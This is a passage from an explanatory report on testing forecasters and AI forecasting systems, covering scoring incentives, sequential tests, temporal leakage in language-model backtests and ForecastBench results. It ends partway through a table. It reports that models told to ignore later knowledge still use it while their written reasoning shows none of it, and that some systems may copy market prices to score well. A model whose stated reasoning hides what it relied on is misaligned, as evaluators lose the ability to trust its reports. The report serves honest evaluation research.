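No contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can remove this incentive completely. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one. Witkowski and colleagues therefore award the prize by lottery. Each of n entrants starts with a 1/n chance of winning. The organisers then add 1/n times the difference between the entrant's score and the average score of the others, where a score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Entrants can't influence each other's scores, so they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their own expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting honestly. In the example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning from reporting 80%, and a 49.4% chance from reporting 95%.

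The lottery picks its winner almost at random. With n entrants, none can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so the best of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. A second design holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of independent questions grows, but this takes a large number of questions. Suppose two honest forecasters differ by 15 percentage points on each of 350 even-odds questions, and one has an expected score that is better by 0.02 per question. Adding up their scores would identify the better forecaster about 99% of the time, while 350 lotteries would do so only about 65% of the time.

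The second design also requires forecasters to believe that the questions are unrelated, an assumption that fails when one election or the conditions of one decade affect them all. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster under every kind of correlation. For example, if every event has the same outcome as the first, the later ones add no information about who forecasts best.

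Dropping the cash prize would not solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues also count the title of superforecaster, which one tournament gave to its top 2%, as a prize. First place on a public ranking could be worth far more to a company that sells forecasts.

### Looking at the record whenever one likes

The sample sizes above assume that the tester decides in advance when to test. But people look at a public track record all the time, and its owner will want to announce a result when the record looks good. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 forecasts from each of two equally good forecasters. They applied a t-test, a standard check on whether an average differs from zero, set to allow a 5% false alarm rate. When the tester could also stop early after 150, 300 or 450 forecasts, the rate rose to 12%.

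Their alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that the market is at least as accurate as the advisor. Suppose the market's forecast for an event is 50% and the advisor's is 70%. By the Brier score, the market is at least as accurate if the true chance is no higher than the midpoint, 60%. A bettor who sides with the advisor multiplies their capital by 0.7/0.6, about 1.17, if the event happens, and by 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 if it doesn't. On average, the bet breaks even at a true chance of 60% and loses money below that.

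If the market is at least as accurate as the advisor on every question, the bettor's expected capital never rises. Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, implies that capital starting at 1 then has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the capital every day and stop when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the advisor's 70% is right each time, the capital grows by about 2% per question and reaches 20 after roughly 140 questions. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) presents a version of the method for testing calibration, which also lets the tester check results and stop at any time.

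In exchange, the test has lower power, and its power falls steeply as the horizon lengthens. To multiply capital from bet to bet, the bettor needs to know the result of one bet before placing the next. When outcomes arrive late, Henzi and Ziegel split the forecasts into separate streams, each containing only forecasts far enough apart, and average the capital across streams. Yearly rounds of ten-year forecasts would need ten streams, the first containing the rounds from 2027, 2037, 2047 and so on. By the end of 2054, no stream would have more than two resolved rounds. A tester who doesn't assume that the 20 forecasts in a round are independent would average their results and treat the round as one bet. With bets like the one above, even a perfect run would by then have raised the capital only to 1.17², or about 1.4, compared with a target of 20.

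Passing Henzi and Ziegel's test also shows only that the advisor was better than the market at some point, because the test rejects the claim that the market is at least as good on every question. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival every Sunday and much worse on other days. With enough data, such a forecaster would pass. Their own method instead produces a range for the average score difference to date. The range is updated after each outcome, and there is a 95% probability that it is correct at every update.

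One study compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019 with online betting odds taken just before each game and converted to probabilities. The betting odds were better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 on the Brier score. Their advantage became clear only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons. An advisor making 20 forecasts a year would need 500 years to make 10,000.

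### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster can pass some tests with neither skill nor luck. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test, whatever the weather turns out to be. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes this result and extends it to a wide class of other tests.

The forecaster has to choose probabilities partly at random. If the method were predictable, an opponent who knew it and controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts would be badly calibrated. Drawing at random between, say, 49% and 51% prevents this, because the opponent knows the odds but not the result of the draw.

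The general proof treats the test as a game between a forecaster, who wants to pass, and an opponent, who wants the forecaster to fail. The forecaster chooses a theory, meaning a rule that gives a probability for tomorrow's outcome after any possible history, and the opponent chooses the sequence of outcomes. Suppose the opponent has to move first and reveal the probabilities that will generate the outcomes. The forecaster can then announce those probabilities and will very probably pass, because a fair test rarely fails a forecaster who tells the truth.

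Under the conditions of game theory's minimax theorem, moving first is no disadvantage to a player who can randomise. So even when the opponent moves second, the forecaster has a way of choosing theories at random that will very probably pass, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs. Because the test is fair to well-informed forecasters, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the world can pass it too.

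Olszewski and Sandroni prove this for every fair test in which any pass is decided after a finite number of outcomes, including any test with a deadline. Keeping the choice of test secret doesn't necessarily help. They show that an ignorant forecaster can still pass if the tester draws at random from a known set of fair tests that use only the forecasts and the outcomes.

Olszewski and Sandroni also construct a test that ignorant forecasters cannot be sure of passing. The forecaster must supply a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every possible history. The test can reject a theory in finite time but can never finally approve one. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail the test, and they do not recommend it with confidence.

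Limits on computing power can also make a test harder to fool. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, found a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving problems believed to be intractable. But efficient algorithms exist that can fool every calibration test, as *Expressible inspections* (2013) points out. *Can theories be tested?* also proves a broader limit: if an efficient algorithm could generate the outcomes, then an efficient forecaster who knows nothing can pass every efficient test that is fair to informed forecasters.

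Comparing forecasters with each other is more promising, an approach that Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein took in 2008. The betting argument explains why it can work. If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, we can score the ignorant one by dividing the probability they gave each outcome by the probability the informed one gave it, then multiplying these ratios together. Each ratio is 1 on average, whatever the ignorant forecaster says. The ignorant forecaster therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting ahead by a factor of 20, even by randomising.

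Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a different test, which checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts that the experts give. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), an informed expert always passes this test, and when one is present, an ignorant expert can pass only in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. Both arguments need at least one expert in the comparison to be well informed, and a ranking of only ignorant forecasters would still put one of them first.

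### What a registry can offer

A public registry of forecasts should therefore not certify advisors as calibrated. Certification can pass an ignorant advisor and, on slow questions, fail a well-informed one. Suppose 350 ten-year questions all depend on one event with a 50% chance. An advisor who correctly forecasts 50% for each will look badly calibrated, because the answers will be either all yes or all no. This problem is smaller for daily weather, because forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast.

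A registry can instead report each advisor's edge over a reference forecast on the same questions. The theorems don't cover a requirement to beat the market, because it isn't fair in their sense. Even an advisor who knows every true probability can't beat a market whose prices already match them. A reliable positive edge is possible for an advisor who knows nothing only if the market is wrong in some predictable way. Where no serious market exists, the registry could collect rival forecasts and a simple base rate on the same day as references.

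The registry would also need to count everyone who enters. With 100 advisors, the betting test's threshold has to rise from 20 to 2,000 to keep the chance of any false success at 5%.

The choice of questions matters as much as their number. If 350 questions fall into 50 unrelated topics of seven questions each, and edges have a correlation of 0.05 only within a topic, the questions carry as much information as about 270 independent ones, compared with 19 if the same correlation links them all. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend accounting for such groups by treating each topic as a unit when calculating the standard error. But unrelated topics may be hard to find over ten years. Paleka and colleagues note that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic is likely to affect almost every question that matters.

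## Why do tests on past events overstate an AI's skill, and can they be repaired?

Telling a small edge from luck takes hundreds of resolved forecasts, and developers don't want to wait for them. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains that a live tournament takes months to show whether a prompt change helped, and by then the news, the questions and the rival bots have changed too. The company therefore does most of its development on Bench to the Future 3, a backtest with 1,907 resolved questions. A new version of the forecasting system can answer all of them within hours for about $2,000.

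A fair backtest gives the system only the information available on the supposed forecast date. This is hard to arrange because the outcomes now appear in newspapers, on websites and in the training data of newer models. Leaked information usually points towards the correct answer, so it makes a system look more skilled than it is.

### Memorised outcomes

A current language model asked to forecast the 2022 football World Cup will give Argentina a probability close to 100%, because its training data include reports of the final. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how a backtest can reward memory instead of foresight.

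Even if a model hasn't memorised an outcome, news written after the forecast date but before the outcome can help it, and a small leak can improve its score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the outcome. The error is then 1 − w times the leak-free error, and the Brier score, where lower is better, is (1 − w)² times the leak-free score. Suppose the leak-free forecast for an event that happened would have been 40%, for a score of 0.36. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. Moving it 30% of the way cuts the score by 51%.

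Leakage also reduces the error score in proportion to what the score would have been without it, so it helps most on questions with surprising outcomes, where a good forecast would look most impressive.

### Uncertain training cutoffs

Developers can try to avoid memorised outcomes by testing a model only on questions that resolved after its training cutoff. But Paleka and colleagues point out that companies publish cutoffs to warn users that a model may lack later information, not to guarantee that it does. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a published cutoff of October 2023. When asked about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, it answered that it had no record of one. After Paleka and colleagues added an instruction saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a lucky guess, because in October the press was already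 discussing a November visit.

A published cutoff may also cover only the main training run, not the user feedback that a company collects later. The standing instructions that a company gives its model can also reveal later events. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

The release date is a safer limit, because developers rarely change a model's weights after release. But using it leaves fewer test questions, all with short horizons.

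### Searching yesterday's web

Most forecasting systems search the web, and in a backtest developers often rely on a search engine's date filter to hide pages published later. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. A language model then graded about 100 pages per question for information from after that date.

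For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained information from after the supposed date that was strong evidence about the outcome, and for 41% at least one page stated the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. All these figures are approximate because the model's grades matched human grades on only 76% of a sample of 134 pages, though most disagreements were small.

Later information got past the filter in several ways. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database that dated from 2017 but whose editors had kept adding launches until 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar linking to news of a launch in December 2023. For a question about whether another country would join NATO, a page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A page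 can also reveal an answer by what it omits. A detailed timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 that lists no war strongly suggests that there wasn't one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much such pages help. They used 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page stating the answer. When a model saw only clean pages, its average Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages at all. When it saw only the pages that leaked strong evidence or the answer, about five per question, the score was 0.108. The average effect over a whole backtest would be smaller, because many questions have no leaking pages.

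Leakage was also more common for older dates. About 46% of the pages that Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. Backtests of long-range forecasts are especially prone to leakage because they have to start from old dates.

A search engine can leak information even if every page it returns is old, because it ranks pages using what people care about now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, the top results were about American politics, although the date only took on that meaning in 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology. A forecaster who saw these results would learn which old stories were going to matter, though nobody can rerun the search engines of those years to prove that the original results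 were different.

### Questions that give away their answers

In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest run in 2025 could include this question because she died in 2022. If she had lived, the question would have stayed open until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A system that can infer it is being tested in 2025, on questions that have all resolved, can therefore infer that the answer is no.

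Paleka and colleagues searched published datasets for questions whose answers could be deduced from the fact that they had already resolved. These made up at least 3.8% of a dataset that Danny Halawi and colleagues built from questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and at least 10% of a dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues. One question in the Halawi dataset asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes.

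This problem is worst for slow outcomes. Suppose a platform has 100 questions about whether certain events will happen before 2040, and five of the events have already happened. Only those five questions have resolved, all as yes, so a system that answered 99% to everything would score nearly perfectly on them. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, which would exclude all 100.

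Writing new questions about past events also creates clues to the answers. Hui Dai and colleagues had a language model generate questions from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. One question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are this specific, though they call the estimate subjective.

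To see how far such clues go, they trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. In the main text, they report accuracy above 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%. In an appendix, they instead report up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. Either result is far too good for a model with no information about the events. The same kind of model reached only 55% and 59% on questions that people had written for Metaculus and Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

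Tests built from later news can also leave out questions. Journalists stop writing about a company after it shuts down, so a question generator is unlikely to produce a question about its revenue. Someone forecasting that revenue a year earlier would have had to allow for the possibility of a shutdown.

### Copying human forecasters

Backtests often compare an AI system with human forecasters who answered the same questions. On Manifold, for example, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they explained their reasoning. A model with those bets in its training data or search results can match the crowd by copying it, so equal scores are no evidence that the model could have produced the forecast itself.

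Human forecasters can also look at the crowd's estimate, but they usually try to beat it. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest showing the AI the past market price and scoring how much its forecast improves on that price, so that it gets no credit for copying.

### Making a model forget

The simplest attempt to deal with memorised outcomes is to tell the model to ignore them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 questions, of which 201 had resolved before all the models' training cutoffs and 276 after all of them. The models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because news coverage of elections and wars is so extensive.

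Reading a model's explanation doesn't reveal whether it used knowledge of later events. When Li and colleagues told the models to reason step by step and ignore later events, 98.8% of the explanations by models trained for reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. Yet these models had a Brier score gap of 0.097 between older and newer questions, compared with 0.067 for the other models.

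The newer questions may have been harder, which could explain some of the gap. Li and colleagues therefore compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204, even though it did slightly better on questions that resolved after both cutoffs. Difficulty cannot explain DeepSeek's advantage, which may have come from knowing the outcomes or only from knowing the news of the preceding weeks, though the instruction should have suppressed both kinds of knowledge.

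A more thorough repair is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) lists Time Machine GPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT as examples, and Ye and colleagues mention Talkie, a "vintage" model with a 1930 cutoff. Training this way keeps later knowledge out of the model if the text is dated correctly. But it requires a new training run for each date, and it tests a different forecaster. Zhang and Stadie note that a model whose training ended before every question would be too outdated to stand in for a frontier model. A good result would therefore be weak evidence about the advisor people actually use.

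### Frozen archives

The most direct way to repair search is to save a copy of the web before the outcome is known. Each question in Bench to the Future 3 comes with tens of thousands of pages that FutureSearch collected before the question resolved. The forecasting system can search only these pages, and the server withholds any page from after the supposed forecast date. This prevents later edits from leaking the outcome.

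The order of search results can still leak information about later events. In the benchmark's second edition, the search tool used live Google rankings and then dropped pages that weren't in the archive. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes an archive whose search avoids this by matching keywords and using word statistics only from documents that predate the forecast. For forecasts made as of July 1, 2026, the archive has about 20.1 million news captures and 684 Wikipedia articles in their last versions before that date. *FutureSim* (2026) uses a similar archive of 7.36 million news articles. About 7.12 million are available from the start, and the rest appear day by day over 88 simulated days so that a system can revise its forecasts as news arrives.

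These archives do not change what a model has memorised. FutureSearch says that its test cannot be contaminated because the future appears in no training data. That is true only until a newer model's training data cover the period in which the questions resolved, and the developers then need new questions and new archives.

Hindcast, a test by Ye and colleagues, replays old Polymarket questions using an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. For each market, a model can read only what people had written by the day before trading closed, or by the end of January 2026 if that was earlier. They tested nine open-weight models on 216 markets, and chose models older than the test period to avoid memorised outcomes. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The largest relative improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179.

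On entertainment questions, however, search introduced many more errors than it corrected. Most of these questions asked whether a certain song would reach number one. The answer was nearly always no, and models without search tended to predict that. Models with search retrieved Reddit posts from excited fans and treated the excitement as evidence.

Hindcast also has a selection problem. To test whether systems can use evidence, Ye and colleagues kept a market only if the archive contained strong evidence for the outcome that occurred. This rule removes cases in which well-supported predictions turned out wrong, so a system that relies on what it reads will score better on these markets than on open questions, which can't be filtered this way. Ye and colleagues also chose roughly equal numbers of yes and no outcomes, although 83% of the resolved markets they started from had ended in no.

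### Filtering the live web

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the live web but adds two checks. First, a model may answer a question only if the model's training cutoff is no later than the forecast date and the question resolved after that date. Second, another language model reads each search result and removes it if it contains information from after the forecast date. This filtering model is given neither the question nor the answer, so it can't selectively keep results that point to the right outcome.

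They tested four models on 300 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The scores below are out of 100 and give more weight to harder question types.

| Model | No search | Search with date limit and filter | Search with date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45 | 56 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 58 | 73 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41 | 59 | 72 |

Removing the filter raised scores by 13 to 16 points. In the main test, which used the filter throughout, the best and worst of 27 model configurations were 11 points apart. A leaky search tool could therefore lift a weak system's score above that of a strong system whose search doesn't leak.

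Ma and colleagues checked 10,000 results that the filter had let through and found later facts in 137, or 1.37%. If a system reads eight results per question and the leaks are independent, about one attempt in ten will include a leak. The filter also removes more than half of all results, including legitimate ones such as schedules of future events, so part of the drop in scores may come from losing good evidence.

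Removing an edited page also doesn't restore its original text. Paleka and colleagues observe that the original may have pointed to the wrong outcome. Without that misleading evidence, the system faces an easier question than forecasters did at the time.

Even with a perfect filter, this test would be very different from forecasting slow outcomes. It scores chosen answers rather than probabilities, and the forecast date is only one day before each question resolves.

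### Checking every claim

TimeSPEC, a method by Zhang, Chen and Stadie, checks the model's reasoning as well as its search results. The model first writes a forecast with reasons. A second step splits the reasons into separate claims and looks up when each became public. If any claim is too recent, the system searches again and writes a new draft. The final forecast uses only the question and the approved claims.

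To measure leakage, Zhang and colleagues weight each claim by its Shapley value, which is how much adding the claim changes the prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the claims could be added. The leakage rate is the share of the total weight from claims that date from after the forecast date. If a forecast rests on three claims with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first dates from after the forecast date, the rate is 60%.

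Three models were tested on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs. For Qwen3.5-35B, ordinary date-limited search produced a leakage rate of 13.1% and a Brier score of 0.146. TimeSPEC reduced the leakage rate to 1.8% but worsened the Brier score to 0.161. On 827 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, date-limited search still produced leakage rates of 17% to 18.5%, and this leakage must have come from web pages. TimeSPEC cut these rates to between 2.7% and 4.2%.

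The score falls more on tasks that reward knowledge of the future. In one test, Qwen had to rank stocks by their returns over the six months from December 2019, before the public knew about COVID-19. A ranking unrelated to the truth would score 0.5. Qwen scored 0.724 with date-limited search, which had a leakage rate of 73%, and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. On US Supreme Court cases, where most of the useful evidence exists before the ruling, the scores were 0.835 with date-limited search and 0.818 with TimeSPEC.

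In the last step, the model making the final forecast still has its memory, which can influence the probability despite the list of approved claims. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks leaked knowledge without removing it. Their leakage rate also covers only the reasons the model writes down, and Li and colleagues found that a forecast can be contaminated although its explanation is clean. Even with TimeSPEC, 12% of the weight behind the stock rankings came from later information.

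### Measuring the leakage that remains

If researchers can't eliminate leakage, they may be able to measure and subtract it. The usual approach compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, did this for 120 series of Google search volumes. The errors of two language models with June 2024 cutoffs rose by 12% and 15% after that date. The errors of two purely numerical models, which had not trained on these series, rose by less than 2%, so the series had not become much harder to predict. The rest of the increase in the language models' errors may reflect lost access to memorised outcomes.

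But a model also has a legitimate advantage soon after its cutoff, because its knowledge of the world is still current. A model trained until June 2024 should forecast July 2024 better than December 2025 even if it has memorised no outcomes. Zhang and Stadie showed this with five leading models and questions from ForecastBench, which regularly poses new questions about events that haven't yet been resolved. They used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the training data should have contained none of the outcomes. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, relative to the human crowd, by up to 0.061 on the Brier score. The usual check would have wrongly attributed this to leakage in all four.

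Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can never show how much leakage has improved a backtest result. If a model's Brier score before its cutoff is 0.10, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.10 to 1, and adding more questions doesn't narrow this range. Scores that stay level across the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either. Estimating leakage requires some outside reference, and they use two.

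The first method compares a model's errors on questions that resolved just before its training cutoff with its errors on those that resolved just after. A sudden jump in error indicates leakage, because memorised outcomes should stop abruptly at the cutoff, while fresh knowledge should fade gradually. This comparison provides little evidence about questions that resolved long before the cutoff.

The second is a similar model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens by 0.05 across its cutoff and the comparison model's worsens by 0.03 over the same dates. The estimated leakage is the difference, 0.02, which is added to the tested model's pre-cutoff Brier score to adjust for leakage. This works only if freshness affects both models equally. An old, weak model benefits little from fresh knowledge, so using one for comparison makes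 the tested model look contaminated. With a well-matched comparison model, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in their main test model. When they deliberately used GPT-3.5-Turbo instead, the estimate rose to 0.055.

To check their methods, they planted leaks of known size. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes only in the first copy's text. A single document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

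The jump method detected the planted leak but overstated its effect, showing a jump of 0.052 when the true average benefit per question was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" in general. This hurt its forecasts after the cutoff and widened the jump. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat a jump as a sign of contamination, not an exact correction to the score.

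Zhang and Stadie then tested DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and found no significant jumps at the models' own cutoffs when they compared them with models from other companies. Five models that had looked contaminated in the simple before-and-after comparison showed no significant leakage after they allowed for freshness. GPT-5.5 did show a jump of 0.078 in a more closely matched comparison, with forecasts that two other models in the GPT-5 family had made before the outcomes were known, but that estimate rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. They also found jumps with this method in the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on dated programming problems, where other evidence had already pointed to contamination.

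The negative results are only weak evidence against leakage, because these tests could reliably detect it only if it changed the Brier score by at least about 0.05, and in some cases 0.11. An advisor's real edge over the market might be 0.01 or 0.02, so the effect of undetected leakage could be several times larger than the skill a backtest is meant to measure.

### What a clean backtest can support

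Backtests are much better at comparing two versions of one system. FutureSearch scores both versions on the same questions and averages the differences, so question difficulty cancels out. Its production system beat the strongest single-model agent in its published comparison by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003, on 1,810 questions. The company also compared its research software with model vendors' software, using the same models, prompts and questions. The vendor's software improved GPT-5.5's score by 0.009 at about four times the cost, but the same change made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at a similar level of effort. This would be hard to show in a live tournament, because too many other things would change at once.

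Leakage that helps both versions equally also cancels out. This is most likely when they use the same model and archive, though a version that searches more thoroughly may find more leaks. It is less likely when the models have different training cutoffs, because one may have memorised outcomes that the other has not.

Reusing a test can also overstate skill, because a team that tries many versions on the same 1,907 questions and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. FutureSearch acknowledges this risk and uses live tournaments scored by other organisations as its final test.

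A reliable comparison would not be enough to certify an advisor for long-range questions, because a clean test can't cover a horizon longer than the time since the model's training cutoff. If the forecast date is earlier than the cutoff, the training data may contain later news, and the question must have resolved by the day of the test. For a current model, this usually limits the horizon to months. The longest horizon for which FutureSearch reports a separate result is 60 days. To backtest ten-year forecasts cleanly, a developer would need a model trained only on text at least ten years old, and the record would belong to that model rather than the one giving advice today.

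## How well do AI forecasters do on questions that were open when they answered?

In a live test, forecasters answer questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so an AI model can't recall the outcomes or look them up. Two continuing live tests compare AI systems with skilled human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which releases new questions every two weeks, and Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of seasonal tournaments. The human forecasters were clearly ahead in both tests in 2024, but by the summer of 2026 neither test showed a reliable difference between them and the best AI systems.

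### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) originally used two kinds of question. Market questions came from four prediction platforms, including Manifold and Polymarket. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. A program generated dataset questions by filling in templates from regularly updated data on conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a certain 30 days than its recent average.

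The program draws each set of questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people, and records the current price of every market question. AI teams receive the set only 24 hours before the deadline, too late to answer it by hand. They give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, at horizons of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years. The leaderboard updates every night as outcomes arrive.

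Early rounds had 1,000 questions, half of them about combinations of two events. Rounds now have 250 market and 250 dataset questions, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025). The average score on each kind counts for half of the total.

The benchmark has also changed how it handles missing forecasts. At first, it filled in 50% for a skipped dataset question and the market price on the due date for a skipped market question, so a system could match the market by skipping every market question. It now fills in 50% for all skipped questions and lists only systems that answer at least 95% of the questions.

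Systems enter at different times and answer different questions, so the organisers adjust for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the Brier score of the market price on the due date. On dataset questions, they estimate difficulty and skill together, using the method for overlapping question sets described earlier.

A new system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after it first submits forecasts, because Bastani and colleagues found that scores take about that long to become reliable. Even then, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there. A preliminary leaderboard typically lists systems after ten days but covers only dataset questions.

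### The finding of likely parity

In the first results, from 2024, superforecasters beat the best language model (p < 0.001), and the models did about as well as members of the public. By October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

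In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI entry, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. A test of whether Cassi's system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14.

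A p-value of 0.41 means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large, in this direction, 41% of the time. The test therefore found no evidence of a difference, but with a small or noisy sample it could miss a real one.

Cassi's system also became the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute gives these questions special weight because they often call for judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up data and base rates, which suits AI. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

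The Forecasting Research Institute said the results were more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI surpassing them. It cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It also said that many confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the rankings could change as more questions resolved.

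### A human baseline from July 2024

A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published a reply titled *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It cites earlier research in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals.

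The age of the baseline is the stronger part of this objection. The lack of updating matters less, because AI systems also submit one set of answers per round. The superforecasters also had some of the benefits of a group, since the benchmark scores the median of their forecasts. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that comparing a crowd's median with a single model favours the humans, but this applies less to Cassi's system, which combines models.

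The models and the superforecasters also answered different questions. By October 2025 the leading model already had none in common with the superforecasters. In the Institute's simulations, difficulty-adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. But a simulation can't show how well a chain of comparisons holds up over two years. On market questions, the method also assumes that beating market prices by a given margin takes as much skill in 2026 as it did in 2024. If markets have become more accurate, it now takes more.

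New human forecasts would settle much of this. The Institute promised to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. In November, Alexander still cited the July announcement when he wrote that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Good Judgment expects a new survey to fix the problem only briefly if the Institute again surveys people once and keeps reusing their answers.

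### What a copied price would score

According to the reply, AI systems may also be copying the market. Entrants to the main leaderboard see the market price recorded ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues had themselves disclosed that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

A reanalysis by a writer using the name Dominus calculated how well a pure copier would do. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions and the benchmark's public code. The leaderboard reports a Brier Index, on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. For market questions it is

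Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(C − edge))

The edge means the same as in earlier sections, and here it is measured against the market price on the due date. C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. A forecaster who matched the due-date price would have an edge of zero and an index of 72.3. The price entrants saw was ten days older and had a Brier score about 0.0076 worse, so copying it would give an index of 70.9.

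| Forecaster | Edge over the due-date price | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|---|
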